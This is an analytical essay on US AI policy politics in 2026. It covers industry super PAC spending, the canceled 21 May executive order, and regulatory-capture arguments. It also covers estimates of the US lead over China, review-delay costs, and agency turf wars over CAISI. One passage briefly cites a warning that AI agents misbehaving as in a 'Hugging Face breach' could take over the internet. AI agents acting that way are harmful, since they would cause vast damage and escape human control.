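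The losses are just as hard to interpret. AI groups spent $4.1 million to $4.8 million, depending on the count, supporting Darline Graham, a Republican senator from South Carolina. She lost a state that Trump had carried by 18 points, to an opponent who called her "Data Center Darline". But a president's party usually loses ground in midterm elections, and 2026 was an especially bad year for Republicans. Graham might have lost by more without the ads, or by less if nobody had been able to link her to data centers.

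Both networks spent most heavily on the June primary in New York's 12th District, where Alex Bores, who wrote New York's AI law, was running. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, found in federal records that they had spent $21.3 million for and against him, out of $50.7 million in all primaries. Public First, which supported Bores, spent about $15 million, and Leading the Future, which opposed him, spent a little over $8 million. Bores lost, but that doesn't prove Leading the Future's ads worked, because the winner, Micah Lasher, was expected to beat him anyway, according to Fortune (2026). Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety, and in Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026), a critic points out that Leading the Future didn't celebrate the result.

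Some candidates accepted help and then took positions their donors opposed. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on ads for Byron Donalds, who won Florida's governorship and supported state AI regulations that the group's funders opposed. Voters often couldn't have known what the donors wanted. The Texas Tribune (2026) reported that one of the network's ads in Texas called a House candidate a "MAGA warrior" and mentioned technology only as a way to "defeat China". He won his primary, but the voters persuaded by that ad were not voting for lighter AI rules.

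A campaign fund can also influence legislators through fear, an effect that can't be measured by how many races it wins. A legislator who watches a network spend $8 million against the author of an AI law may decide not to write one. That was probably the purpose of the campaign against Bores, and an observer quoted in Fortune said this sort of spending is partly a signal to other politicians. The size of this effect is unknown because nobody can count the bills that legislators decided not to introduce.

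The threat of industry spending seems to have weakened during 2026. After the Bores race, OpenAI employees objected so strongly that Greg Brockman dropped a plan to give Leading the Future another $25 million. Sledge calculated that by late October only 5% of the AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Leading the Future started the cycle with around $100 million and, according to Stan, finished it with just over $20 million. A former Biden adviser told NDTV Profit that members of Congress would now be "much more frightened" of voters than of the industry's money. The adviser works for a progressive group and would like this to be true, but Donalds's change of position is consistent with it.

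### The order canceled on 21 May

The clearest case of companies and investors changing a federal decision in 2026 involved an executive order on AI and cybersecurity rather than an election. Officials had spent months negotiating the order and had consulted executives from across the industry. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted it because he feared that AI-led cyberattacks could badly disrupt the banking system. Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, also supported it. Former Trump strategist Steve Bannon and more than 60 other figures on the populist right had written to Trump days earlier asking for mandatory testing of advanced models, a much stronger measure.

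On Wednesday 20 May the White House invited the leaders of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft to a signing ceremony for an order the next afternoon. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that on Thursday morning David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, called the president without telling the officials in charge. He relayed an industry worry that voluntary review could become a licensing system, slow American developers down and give China the lead. About three hours before the ceremony, with some executives already on planes to Washington, the White House canceled it. Trump told reporters that he "didn't like certain aspects" of the order and didn't want to get in the way of America's lead.

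Accounts differ on who persuaded him. Frazier and Rozenshtein name only Sacks, and Hindustan Times reports that Wiles blamed a last-minute call from him. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) describes an overnight campaign by Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and Sacks, and Fortune named the same three men in May. These accounts could all be true if Sacks called last. White House officials didn't know about his call at the time, so they could easily have missed others. Their version is also convenient for them because it blames one former colleague. Lennett attributes to Sacks the remark that the order was "just something doomers wanted", but Frazier and Rozenshtein attribute it to an unnamed source explaining Trump's decision, so Sacks may never have said it.

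The reports also seem to conflict over whether the order was mandatory. The early drafts that Bloomberg described were mandatory, and some officials had publicly compared the plan to an "FDA for AI", referring to the agency that approves drugs before they are sold. The draft that leaked in May was voluntary and explicitly ruled out licensing. The reports probably describe different drafts. If so, officials had already dropped the mandatory requirements during the negotiations, and the phone calls stopped a voluntary version.

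Wiles and Bessent then urged Trump to reconsider, and he signed on 2 June. Lennett compared the two texts and found them nearly identical, except that the time the government could have with a model before other partners got access fell from 90 days to 30. Sacks reportedly objected to licensing, but the May draft had already disclaimed it in the same words as the final order, so the callers won only a shorter possible delay.

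There was a decent argument for that on the merits. Frazier and Rozenshtein, who supported the order, conceded that the 90-day window was a real drawback and that the government's testing center might not keep up. They cited a recent three-month period in which companies released six models. At that rate, if every model qualified and used the full window, reviewers would be handling about six models at a time with a 90-day window and about two with a 30-day window. But officials could have made this change during their months of negotiation without canceling anything.

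Bannon's side had more than 60 signatures and most of the public behind it, but the callers could reach the president directly. They did so again in the summer, when Musk, Zuckerberg and Huang each spoke to Trump and stalled a plan for an industry-funded regulator that many other executives supported. Administration officials have complained to the companies that it is hard to build a consensus when chief executives go straight to the president, according to Hindustan Times. Money may help explain why he takes their calls, but he had also heard from Bessent and Wiles, who didn't need to donate to reach him. He seems to have followed whoever agreed with his existing view that regulation helps China.

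### Why would a company ask for regulation?

Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI and other executives have asked for more government oversight, and some officials suspect that the leading developers want rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow. In October 2025 Sacks accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fearmongering" (Lee 2026, *The AI Safety Executive Order That Wasn't*). Vice President JD Vance said in September 2026 that it felt odd to have so many AI companies begging for regulation, and compared it to a "Trojan horse".

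The economist Bruce Yandle turned this suspicion into a theory in 1983. Baptists supported laws against selling alcohol on Sundays for moral reasons, and bootleggers benefited because the laws closed their legal competitors for a day. Yandle argued that lasting regulations often have both kinds of supporter, with some making the moral argument and others standing to profit. The R Street Institute applies this to AI, with safety advocates as the Baptists and the biggest developers as the bootleggers. It accepts that many of the advocates are sincere and that companies may share their concerns, but argues that the harm to competition would be the same.

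A large AI developer may be glad to pay the fixed cost of complying with a rule if the rule hurts its rivals more. If compliance costs $10 million a year, that is 2% of revenue for a developer with sales of $500 million and 0.02% for one with sales of $50 billion. To test the accusation that a large developer supports a rule for this reason, one should look at whom the rule would burden.

California's SB 53, which Anthropic endorsed, doesn't look much like an attempt to hold back start-ups, because its revenue floor exempts them until they are no longer small. Pre-release review of the most capable models would also be a poor way for a leading company to hold back its followers, since it falls first on whoever is ahead. But Anthropic had already published a safety framework before California required one, so it had to change little to comply with SB 53, while competitors such as Meta had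 to do more. Zuckerberg, Huang and Musk also objected to the industry-funded regulator, partly because they feared it would concentrate power in OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. That concern is more plausible than the claim that leading companies use regulation to hold back start-ups, because companies that help to run a regulator can influence every rule it writes.

Experts have mostly worried about the opposite problem. For the 2024 paper *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts about what regulatory capture would look like in the United States. The experts were mainly concerned that companies would bring about no regulation, weak regulation or regulation that favored some goals too heavily over others. Only the last of these resembles what Sacks described. Fifteen of the 17 said companies exert influence through agenda-setting, or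 steering which questions officials take up, and 13 mentioned advocacy such as lobbying. Ten mentioned influence over academic research, and nine mentioned the management of information. These counts reflect how many experts mentioned each channel, not how well it works, and the interviews predate the AI super PACs. But a company can set the agenda even while sincerely asking for rules, because officials who spend their time on the risks developers describe have less time for the risks developers would rather not discuss.

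Amodei replied to Sacks in October 2025 that Anthropic had supported SB 53's exemption for smaller companies and had proposed an early version of it. He added that hurting start-ups would make no sense because they were among Anthropic's most important customers. When the company gave $20 million to Public First's nonprofit arm in February 2026, it said it didn't want to "sit on the sidelines" while "vast resources" went to groups opposed to regulation, WYSU (2026) reported. Anthropic has also barred the nonprofit from spending the company's money on elections, according to Sledge, although Amodei personally gave $1 million to the super PAC network.

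The reply about start-ups is convincing for SB 53, but it doesn't address large rivals and wouldn't cover a future licensing system with no exemption. The opponents of regulation have financial interests too. Nvidia sells chips to most of the industry and would lose sales if training slowed down. Sacks's firm holds stakes in SpaceX, which owns xAI, and in many AI start-ups. Hindustan Times reports that some administration officials privately looked into whether he could profit from blocking rules, but not that they found he would. If a financial stake discredits Anthropic's case for regulation, it also discredits its opponents' case against it.

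## How do competition with China and the AI investment boom affect officials' choices?

People who oppose binding rules may profit from their position and still be right. AI investment is supporting growth and share prices, and a rule that frightened investors could help end the boom. Rules can also delay useful products, such as new drugs or tools that find software flaws before criminals do. If American developers slow down while Chinese ones don't, the most powerful AI could end up under an authoritarian government, outside the reach of American law. An official who believed these arguments could reject a safety rule without considering donors.

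### What AI adds to growth

The Commerce Department first estimated that the US economy grew at an annual rate of 3.4% from July to September 2026, then raised its estimate to 4.3%. In the first estimate, business investment grew at a 12.7% rate, the fastest since 2020, according to *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment* (Rainey, 2026). Spending on computers and related equipment rose at a 37.4% rate. Chatham House, a British think tank, cites an industry estimate that the biggest data-center operators would spend $527 billion on capital investments worldwide in 2026.

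These figures make AI's contribution to growth look larger than it is. GDP measures what a country produces, and statisticians add it up as:

*GDP = consumption + investment + government spending + exports − imports*

If a company buys $1 million of chips from Taiwan, investment and imports both rise by $1 million, so GDP stays the same. Menzie Chinn found in Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026) that investment in computers and software added about as much to US third-quarter growth as imports of computers and chips subtracted. Analysts quoted in the Russian newspaper Kommersant's *Импорт оборудования для ИИ в третьем квартале снизил рост ВВП США* estimated that these imports subtracted about 1.5 percentage points. If the investment added a similar amount, it was equal to roughly a third of the 4.3% growth, but AI's net contribution after imports was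 almost zero. Kommersant counted the imports without the matching investment when it concluded that AI spending is holding growth back.

This accounting leaves out the effect of share prices on spending. The National Memo's *Third-Quarter Growth Driven By AI Bubble Still Leaves Economy Vulnerable* argues that richer households were spending their stock gains, because consumption grew at a 3.8% rate while total wages had risen only 0.6% in a year after inflation. A fall in AI shares would reverse this effect. Nvidia alone lost roughly $1 trillion in value in the days after Jensen Huang resigned as chief executive in November, according to Lau and colleagues. If households spend 3 cents less a year for every dollar of shares they lose, a fairly typical assumption, a $1 trillion loss would cut annual spending by up to $30 billion, or about 0.1% of GDP. A loss ten times as large would cut it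 by about 1% of GDP, enough to cause a recession in a weak year.

Voters blame presidents even for recessions that presidents did little to cause. If AI shares crashed a month after a president signed an AI law, opponents would blame the law, even if the shares had been overpriced before it was signed. The safest choice for a president who worries about this is not to sign any AI law.

Trump has also claimed credit for the boom. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Trump increasingly treats American dominance in AI as central to his legacy. Five days before the midterms, he cited the new growth figures and told reporters that the country was "doing unbelievably well", but his party lost. Growth that goes mainly into data centers and share prices may not win many votes, so fear of a crash is probably a stronger motive than the wish to take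 credit for growth.

A testing rule wouldn't necessarily cause a crash. If investors discount future profits by 10% a year, a rule that delays all of a developer's profits by 30 days lowers the company's value by 1 − 1.1^(−30/365), or about 0.8%. A 90-day delay lowers it by about 2.3%. Share prices often move that much in a day. Investors could lose much more if they expected a short review to turn into a licensing system, or if the rule let a competitor take the company's customers.

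There has been one small test of how investors react to a delay. Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November and announced on 30 November that it had postponed training its next model by at least six weeks. Its shares rose about 7% that morning, according to *Same Song, New Ticker*, a skeptical blog post by Tech Trenches. Investors don't seem to have panicked, but the rise is weak evidence of how they value safety, because index funds had to buy the stock that day and the company had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in its October prospectus.

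### How far behind are Chinese developers?

Trump said on 10 September that the United States led China in AI by "a pretty good period" and added, "I would say a year", The Straits Times reported. Most measured estimates are shorter.

Researchers usually estimate the American lead by giving American and Chinese models the same tests. They find the date when an American model first reached the Chinese model's score, then count the months until the Chinese model came out. Epoch AI, which combines many tests into one index, found that Chinese models had trailed by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. CAISI put the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 about eight months behind, using nine tests in five subjects. Two tests had private questions, which makes it harder for a developer to inflate its score by training on them. Amodei thinks US developers are rarely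 more than six to 12 months ahead, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

The measured gap between American and Chinese AI depends heavily on the test. SPAR (2026), a research project, found that it varied almost fivefold between metrics. In July, Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026) reported that Kimi K3, a new model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, had "all but erased" the American lead after it beat the top US models at one kind of coding. But the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a government evaluation, found it significantly weaker than the best models at hacking. Kimi K3 ranked third in the world on a general index in July and ninth by mid-September, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026).

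Percentage gaps are even less reliable. In October, an analyst quoted in The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026) put the American lead at a record low of 3%, based on a set of tests where DeepSeek scored 81.1 and Anthropic's best model scored 83.4. The following month, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported a gap of 28% on a different index, where the best Chinese model scored 47 and the best American one scored 65. New American models had come out in between, and the second index had changed its methods. Neither percentage measures time. If the leading models all score above 80 out of 100, a two-point gap might take a week or half a year to close.

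Someone who opposes a rule can therefore nearly always find a recent estimate that shows the lead in danger.

### What a delay would cost

In a 2025 interview with ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, Amodei said that a country two years ahead could perhaps use six months of that lead for safety. The longest review under Trump's June order is 30 days, and the canceled May draft allowed 90. The table shows how much of the lead each review period would use up if every day of review delayed progress by a day.

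| Size of the US lead | 30-day review | 90-day review |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months (Trump's claim) | 8% | 25% |
| 8 months (CAISI on DeepSeek V4) | 12% | 37% |
| 7 months (Epoch AI's average) | 14% | 42% |
| 4 months (Epoch AI's smallest gap) | 25% | 74% |

A day of government review usually sets a developer back by less than a day, because the developer can train its next model while the government tests the current one. Suppose a company takes *b* days to build each model, and each model then waits *w* days for release. If building continues during the wait, model number *n* comes out on day *nb + w*, so every release is late by the same *w* days and the delays don't accumulate.

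The waits add up if work on each model can't begin until the previous model's wait ends. If each model takes *b* days to build and then waits *w* days, model number *n* comes out on day *n(b + w)*. Over four models, a 30-day wait would add 120 days and a 90-day wait would add 360, almost the whole lead that Trump claimed. This could happen if developers needed each model to help build the next and a rule stopped them from using it during the review. A rule that covers only public release leaves them free to use the model internally.

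Amodei has proposed that Congress bar developers from using a much stronger model to improve future models for its first 60 to 90 days. The delays are meant to accumulate. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, simulated applying this rule to every model improvement from January 2027. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) reports that it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version on itself, which would delay these milestones by about two and four weeks, respectively, if it continued throughout.

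By contrast, the group estimated that Anthropic's six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though it thinks this estimate is slightly low. Anthropic postponed pretraining, the long first stage of building a model, but continued its smaller-scale research. The delay also happens only once, while a waiting period applies to each new model.

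Amodei called the same six weeks "very substantial". He and Lifland could both be right, since one company can fall weeks behind its competitors while AI progress as a whole barely slows. The simulation's results are very uncertain, and the AI Futures Project has some reason to find a short slowdown inadequate because it wants a much longer one. If its estimate is roughly right, the delay barely reduces the national lead but also gives the world almost no extra time, so its value depends on what Anthropic does with the six weeks.

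An earlier delay also did the country little harm. According to Tech Trenches, Amodei has said that Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June and probably gave up much of its lead of several months. It could have lost that lead to other American companies as well as Chinese ones. In July, models from Anthropic and OpenAI still ranked ahead of Kimi K3.

Slowing American developers might also slow Chinese ones. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) point out in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* that some of China's capability comes from the United States, through smuggled chips, espionage and distillation (training a model on a stronger model's outputs). They argue that officials should ask how large the gap would be if American developers slowed down. Suppose the lead is seven months, American progress stops for three, and Chinese developers get a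 third of their progress from American models. If that third stops too, they gain two months instead of three, and the lead falls to five. Nobody knows the real fraction, and Chinese developers could keep learning for a while from models that are already public.

Trump sees the contest as winner-takes-all. "You're going to have a winner and a loser", he said in September, according to IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Losing such a contest is much worse, but not every delay is dangerous. If there is a finish line and the United States would cross it a year ahead, it would still win after a 30-day delay. The delay matters only if the American lead would otherwise be 30 days or less. Officials can't rule that out, but they would need a reason to think it likely.

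### Has policy followed the China argument?

If officials oppose rules because the US lead over China is too small, they should become more willing to accept rules as it grows. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian describes asking people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, and none had a clear answer. Officials can say that a narrow lead makes slowing down too risky, or that a wide lead is an advantage the country shouldn't waste. Trump described a one-year lead as "a lot" and still opposed new restrictions.

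Qian also disputes some common reasons for expecting China to catch up. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, for example, but lacks the advanced chips to turn more power into computation. Of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers working at US institutions in 2019, 87 were still at US institutions in 2025.

Chip exports are a better test of whether the administration acts on its own argument, because chips matter more to the race than a month-long review. In December 2025, after months of lobbying by Huang, the administration agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 AI chips to approved Chinese customers. By 11 May 2026, the Commerce Department had licensed nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, according to records described by Lau and colleagues. These included 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, both of which the Pentagon now lists as Chinese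 military companies. On 21 May, Trump canceled the voluntary review order, partly because he didn't want to endanger the lead over China.

Supporters of chip sales argue that the sales keep Chinese developers dependent on American hardware and take customers from the Chinese chipmaker Huawei. Their concern is real, since DeepSeek is already moving to Huawei's chips. But restrictions seem to be slowing Chinese developers now. Zhipu has reportedly postponed releases because it has less access to advanced chips, and Tom's Hardware suggests that limits on chips and distillation could widen the American lead, now three to six months, to about nine. This is a rough guess, but it implies that the limits could add at least three months to the lead, much more than a 30-day review would take away.

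The policy later became more consistent. None of the licensed chips had shipped by May, and Nvidia says it has since halted H200 shipments to China. On 16 November, the Commerce Department issued a rule to close a loophole that let Chinese developers rent restricted chips through data centers abroad. By then the administration was under pressure from both parties in Congress. Huang had just resigned after admitting to an affair with a woman whom US officials suspected of being a Chinese intelligence asset. Trump and Vance pressed Nvidia's directors to reinstate him, and he returned within 11 days. Trump may have intervened out of friendship or worry about the $1 trillion loss, but a wish to beat China does not easily explain his decision.

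China also regulates its own developers. Since August 2023, its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services have required companies to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms before offering the public a service that could influence opinion. Moonshot and DeepSeek narrowed the gap while these rules were in force, so requiring checks before release doesn't seem to stop a country from competing. The comparison is limited because the Chinese rules largely concern political content and don't restrict training. Chinese officials have also warned about AI's threats to security. Gold (2026), in *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety*, notes that Trump's call to leave AI "exactly where it is" contrasted even with Chinese leader Xi Jinping's position.

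### Would limits on AI development last?

Even an official who wanted to slow AI down might doubt that limits would hold. In *Regulating AI Development*, a Hoover Institution paper, Koonin (2026) gives three reasons. First, inspectors can't verify limits on AI as they can limits on nuclear weapons. Enriching uranium takes large, detectable facilities, whereas training a model looks much like any other work in a data center, and anyone can copy the finished model in seconds. Second, countries abandon agreements when compliance requires them to give up too much, and AI brings both military and economic advantages. Third, AI's benefits in medicine, farming and education create so many supporters that Koonin thinks no administration could keep limits in place indefinitely.

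The argument that AI development is hard to verify is weaker for frontier models than for smaller ones. Koonin writes that a bedroom could serve as a laboratory, but the example is a model with 70 billion parameters, which is far from the frontier. Chatham House cites a projection by OpenAI's chief executive that one training run for a future frontier model could need $100 billion in capital. A project of that size is hard to hide, although inspectors would still struggle to tell what the computers were doing.

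Koonin's argument about self-interest is stronger. Chatham House likewise considers an enforceable agreement politically untenable for now, since China can't accept outside access to confidential models and the United States sees no reason to constrain its industry by treaty. The two governments did agree in September to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei (2026) welcomed in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Lifland, by contrast, thinks the United States should pause and try hard to negotiate a slowdown with China, because he expects that making advanced AI safe will take many years, far longer than any American lead.

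Most Americans tell pollsters that AI is moving too fast. But Koonin argues that opposition to AI is mostly about how people use it and how much energy it needs, not about whether the United States should stay at the frontier. The midterm votes against data centers are consistent with this view.

None of this rules out binding domestic regulation. Koonin himself would require developers to keep detailed records of their models' capabilities, safety tests and incidents, and to give a government body confidential access to them. He objects to requiring approval before release and to laws that slow Western developers without slowing others.

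He also wants the government to help secure model weights, the files of numbers that make up a trained model, because a country can lose its lead through theft as well as delay. Suppose a rule delays American developers once by 30 days but makes it less likely that a rival will steal the best American model and erase a one-year lead. Considering only the race, the rule helps if it lowers the chance of theft by more than 30/365, or about eight percentage points. Stealing one model would probably erase only part of the lead, since the thief would still lack American chips and expertise, so the rule would have to lower the chance of theft further to make up for the delay. A 30-day test of a model's hacking skills doesn't protect its weights, so this argument supports security requirements more than pre-release review.

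Anthropic gave security as a main reason for its six-week delay. It has moved the training of sensitive models to isolated computers and fixed more than 18,000 internal vulnerabilities, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). Outsiders can't check whether the company changed its schedule, but the security work would be useful either way. Distillation is another threat. On 8 September, the FBI, the NSA and CISA accused Chinese developers of using it to extract capabilities from advanced American models.

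An accident could also cause the United States to lose its lead. Amodei (2026) warned in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that within six to 12 months, a group of AI agents that behaved as badly as those in the Hugging Face breach, but were more capable, might take over the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. After such a disaster, Congress might impose much harsher limits than a 30-day review. Amodei's company would benefit if the public saw it as more careful than its competitors, but the July breaches did happen.

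An official who cared only about beating China should therefore support at least some security rules. Fear of blame may explain why so few do. Opponents could blame every member of Congress who voted for an AI law if a Chinese model later took the lead, whereas the company would get most of the blame if hackers stole a model that no law had protected.

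## Why do agencies and congressional committees compete over AI oversight?

Appointed officials and legislators may agree that the government should oversee frontier AI and still fight over which of them should do it. Appointed officials don't face elections, but they can lose their job, their budget or their authority over a subject, and they may want to work in industry later. Legislators have similar worries as members of committees.

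### Credit, blame and turf

*The Politics of Blame Avoidance* (Weaver, 1986) traced blame avoidance to voters' greater sensitivity to losses than to gains. Politicians therefore keep awkward questions off the agenda, pass decisions to someone else, look for scapegoats or switch sides when a position becomes popular. They may even give up power over a decision that could have earned them credit. Hinterleitner and Sager (2016) say officeholders in general also fear blame because it threatens what they want from a career in public service.

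Appointed officials have good reason to fear being blamed for failures. Poul Nielsen and Don Moynihan found that performance data made elected officials more willing to hold bureaucrats responsible, but only when the data showed poor results, according to The Mandarin's *Politicians happy to blame public servants*. An agency will therefore get little thanks for correctly finding an AI model safe, but plenty of blame if it clears one that later helps hackers rob a bank.

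If blame were all that mattered, every agency would avoid testing AI models. In 2026 several wanted to do it. Herrera, Reuben and Ting (2014), in *Turf Wars*, offer a model of why officials hold on to such work. One agency controls a task and can keep it, give it to a rival or share it. Sharing gets more done, but the rival might win the credit. In a version where the credit has a fixed value and effort costs nothing, the agency shares only if:

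*m × θ₂ > β × (1 − p)*

Here θ₂ is how much work the rival would add, *m* is how much the agency cares about each unit of work, β is the value of the credit (a promotion, for example), and *p* is the agency's chance of still winning the credit if it shares. If the agency's own contribution is θ₁, then *p* = (1 + θ₁ − θ₂)/2.

Suppose the agency can contribute 0.6 units of work and its rival 0.8. Sharing the task would raise the total from 0.6 to 1.4, but the agency's chance of winning the credit would fall from 100% to 40%. If the agency values each unit of work at *m* and the credit at β, it shares only if 0.8*m* is greater than 0.6β. It therefore keeps the task if β is more than about 1.3 times *m*, and the public gets less than half the work it could have had.

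Herrera and colleagues also had people play a version of this game for money, with a prize that grew with output. Players kept the task to themselves 84% of the time when the model predicted a turf war, and less than 6% when it predicted delegation or collaboration. Pairs in the turf-war condition earned 31% of the maximum payoff, compared with 89% in the collaboration condition. The players had no laws to follow and no president who could order them to share, so the experiment shows that the incentive affects people's behavior but not how strong it is in Washington.

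Agencies also turn work down. In a review of James Q. Wilson's book *Bureaucracy*, davekasten, a policy consultant, recounts that the Agriculture Department tried to give away the food stamp program, which was two-thirds of its budget, and that the FBI didn't want money to investigate drug trafficking. Wilson thought agencies mostly want to keep doing what they already do. But testing AI models fits existing missions at several agencies, including measurement, cybersecurity and protecting banks, so more than one could see it as its own work.

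### The contest inside the administration

In the spring of 2026, Anthropic's Mythos model gave four offices a claim to AI oversight. The table shows what each office stood to gain and how it had fared by early December.

| Office and its head | What it stood to gain | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Treasury, Scott Bessent | Warning of AI-led attacks on banks | Got the June order it wanted, in a weaker form |
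| National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross | A say over which models the government tests, and how | Put the order into effect, then lost his job in November |
| Commerce, Howard Lutnick | Keeping CAISI, the government's main testing body, and its ties to developers | Lost much of its control over CAISI |
| White House science office, Michael Kratsios | Authority over testing without having to build a testing body | Was due to oversee senior CAISI staff jointly with Cairncross |

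Bessent's interest is the easiest to understand. If an AI-led attack caused a banking crisis, people would blame the Treasury secretary even if he'd had no say over the model, so he had little to lose by asking for a say. Kratsios's office exists largely to coordinate other agencies. He had worked for the investor Peter Thiel and spent nearly four years at the start-up Scale AI, according to Mint's *A Peter Thiel protégé is leading Trump’s AI strategy against China*. An official who might return to industry has a reason not to anger future employers, though no reporting shows that this affected Kratsios's decisions.

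The offices also disagreed about policy. Bessent and Cairncross often pushed for more scrutiny of AI models, while Kratsios worried more about slowing American companies down. Each side could sincerely believe that running the tests itself would make the country safer or richer, so the dispute over who should run them was also about how strict oversight should be.

The June order was a win for Cairncross and Bessent, according to *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal report republished by Hindustan Times. The order put the NSA in charge of a classified testing process. Some officials complained that Cairncross was taking too much control and that the order gave a new group work CAISI was already doing.

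Lutnick may have tried to share control of CAISI. According to CNA, a senior Commerce official told The Information that Lutnick invited Kratsios and Cairncross in about April to manage it with him. A White House official told The Information that coordination problems with Commerce were the reason for moving CAISI's leaders closer to the White House. Each account makes the official's own side look reasonable. Lutnick may have made the offer because he expected to lose CAISI altogether, which would fit the turf-war model.

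In October, Trump named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to coordinate AI policy among agencies fighting over it. Congress had created Clayton's post in 2004 to end a similar conflict, because the commission on the September 11 attacks thought 14 competing intelligence agencies were bad at combining their information.

Cairncross lost his job the following month. Banks, airlines and federal agencies had suffered outages as they installed patches for software flaws that AI had found, and Democrats accused the administration of being slow to explain them. Hindustan Times' *White House Replaces Cybersecurity Official After Tech Outages* quotes no official reason, but a person familiar with the change said that Trump supported firing Cairncross because he lacked the credentials for the job. Senators had already raised his lack of experience at his confirmation, but the White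 House did not replace him until November, after the outages, which makes the firing look like scapegoating.

But Susie Wiles, who had often sided with Cairncross, was also no longer chief of staff, and replacing him was one of the first tasks of her successor, Stephen Miller. Cairncross's replacement, Kirsten Davies, had run cybersecurity at large companies, so the stated reason for firing him may have been true as well. Firing him might not even protect the president from blame. In experiments by David Miller and Andrew Reeves, summarized by PoliSciData, people thought better of executives who accepted responsibility for a crisis than of those who deflected it.

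### What happened to CAISI

The Biden administration founded the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 within NIST, the Commerce Department's standards agency. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and said people had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. Its work hardly changed, according to FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute*. It continued to test models, write voluntary standards and serve as the industry's main contact in government. In autumn 2026 it was renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), a name that includes Trump's preferred term for AI.

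The center's leaders changed as often as its name. Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, took over in April 2026. The administration pushed him out after four days because of his ties to Anthropic, according to Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year*. Anthropic had been in a dispute with the government since at least February, when the Pentagon effectively blacklisted it for refusing to loosen safeguards on autonomous weapons and surveillance. Burns's successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months* notes that the administration didn't explain why. Arvind Raman, the head of NIST, has run the center since then, and it has no permanent director.

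CAISI lost its public role between those two departures. In May, White House officials told it to take down an announcement of its agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. In June, Cairncross and others told it to stop publishing its assessments while the administration put the new order into effect. A White House national security memo that month named security officials in its section on AI threats but left out CAISI. The center did later publish an assessment of Kimi K3 with the UK's institute, but a finding that a Chinese model is weak at hacking embarrasses no American company or official. In early November, AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* still described the center as having stopped publishing its research.

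Officials had a decent reason for some secrecy, since a detailed report on how well a model hacks could help criminals choose which model to use. Secrecy also protects officials from blame, because voters can't see who ignored a finding that a model is dangerous if the government never published it.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) gets $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget. At their July-to-September pace, OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia would together spend more than twice CAISI's budget on federal lobbying in a year. OpenAI has asked the government to give CAISI more money and responsibility. The company may value good tests, but it also has reason to prefer oversight by a civilian unit that it knows and that can't block a release over oversight by security officials who might delay one.

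On 12 October, The Information reported that three senior officials from the center would move to the White House and report to Kratsios and Cairncross. Two former officials later told AP that staff had been reporting to the White House informally. Critics fear the White House could soften or bury findings that would hurt technology companies. Others argue that being closer to Trump could bring the center more attention and perhaps more money.

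The center had little independence to lose. While it was still formally part of Commerce, the White House had already removed one director within a week and stopped the center's publications. Its reports had mattered because outsiders could read them, and the June halt reduced that access more than the October move did. The move may also have given the center more influence, but a larger budget, a permanent director or a decision that changed because of its tests would be better evidence of that than proximity to the president. By early November, the center had neither a larger budget nor a permanent director. Influence that depends on a patron can also disappear quickly, as it did for the staff assigned to Cairncross a month later.

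### What appointed officials own

Federal ethics law generally bars officials from working on matters that affect their own investments unless they sell those investments or get a waiver. David Sacks advised Trump on AI and cryptocurrency as a special government employee. People in this category may work for the government for up to 130 days a year, and private employers can keep paying them. In a letter questioning Sacks's position, Senator Warren's office (2025) pointed out that special government employees face looser ethics rules because their service is meant to be short.

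Sacks and his firm, Craft Ventures, sold more than $200 million in cryptocurrency and related holdings, at least $85 million of it his own, according to Weiss (2025). In March 2025 the White House counsel gave him a waiver, published by The Lever, to work on general policy for the digital-asset industry. His remaining stakes in private companies in that industry made up less than 3.8% of his investments, according to a letter posted by the Senate Banking Committee. That could still be a large sum, up to $19 million for someone with, for example, $500 million in investments.

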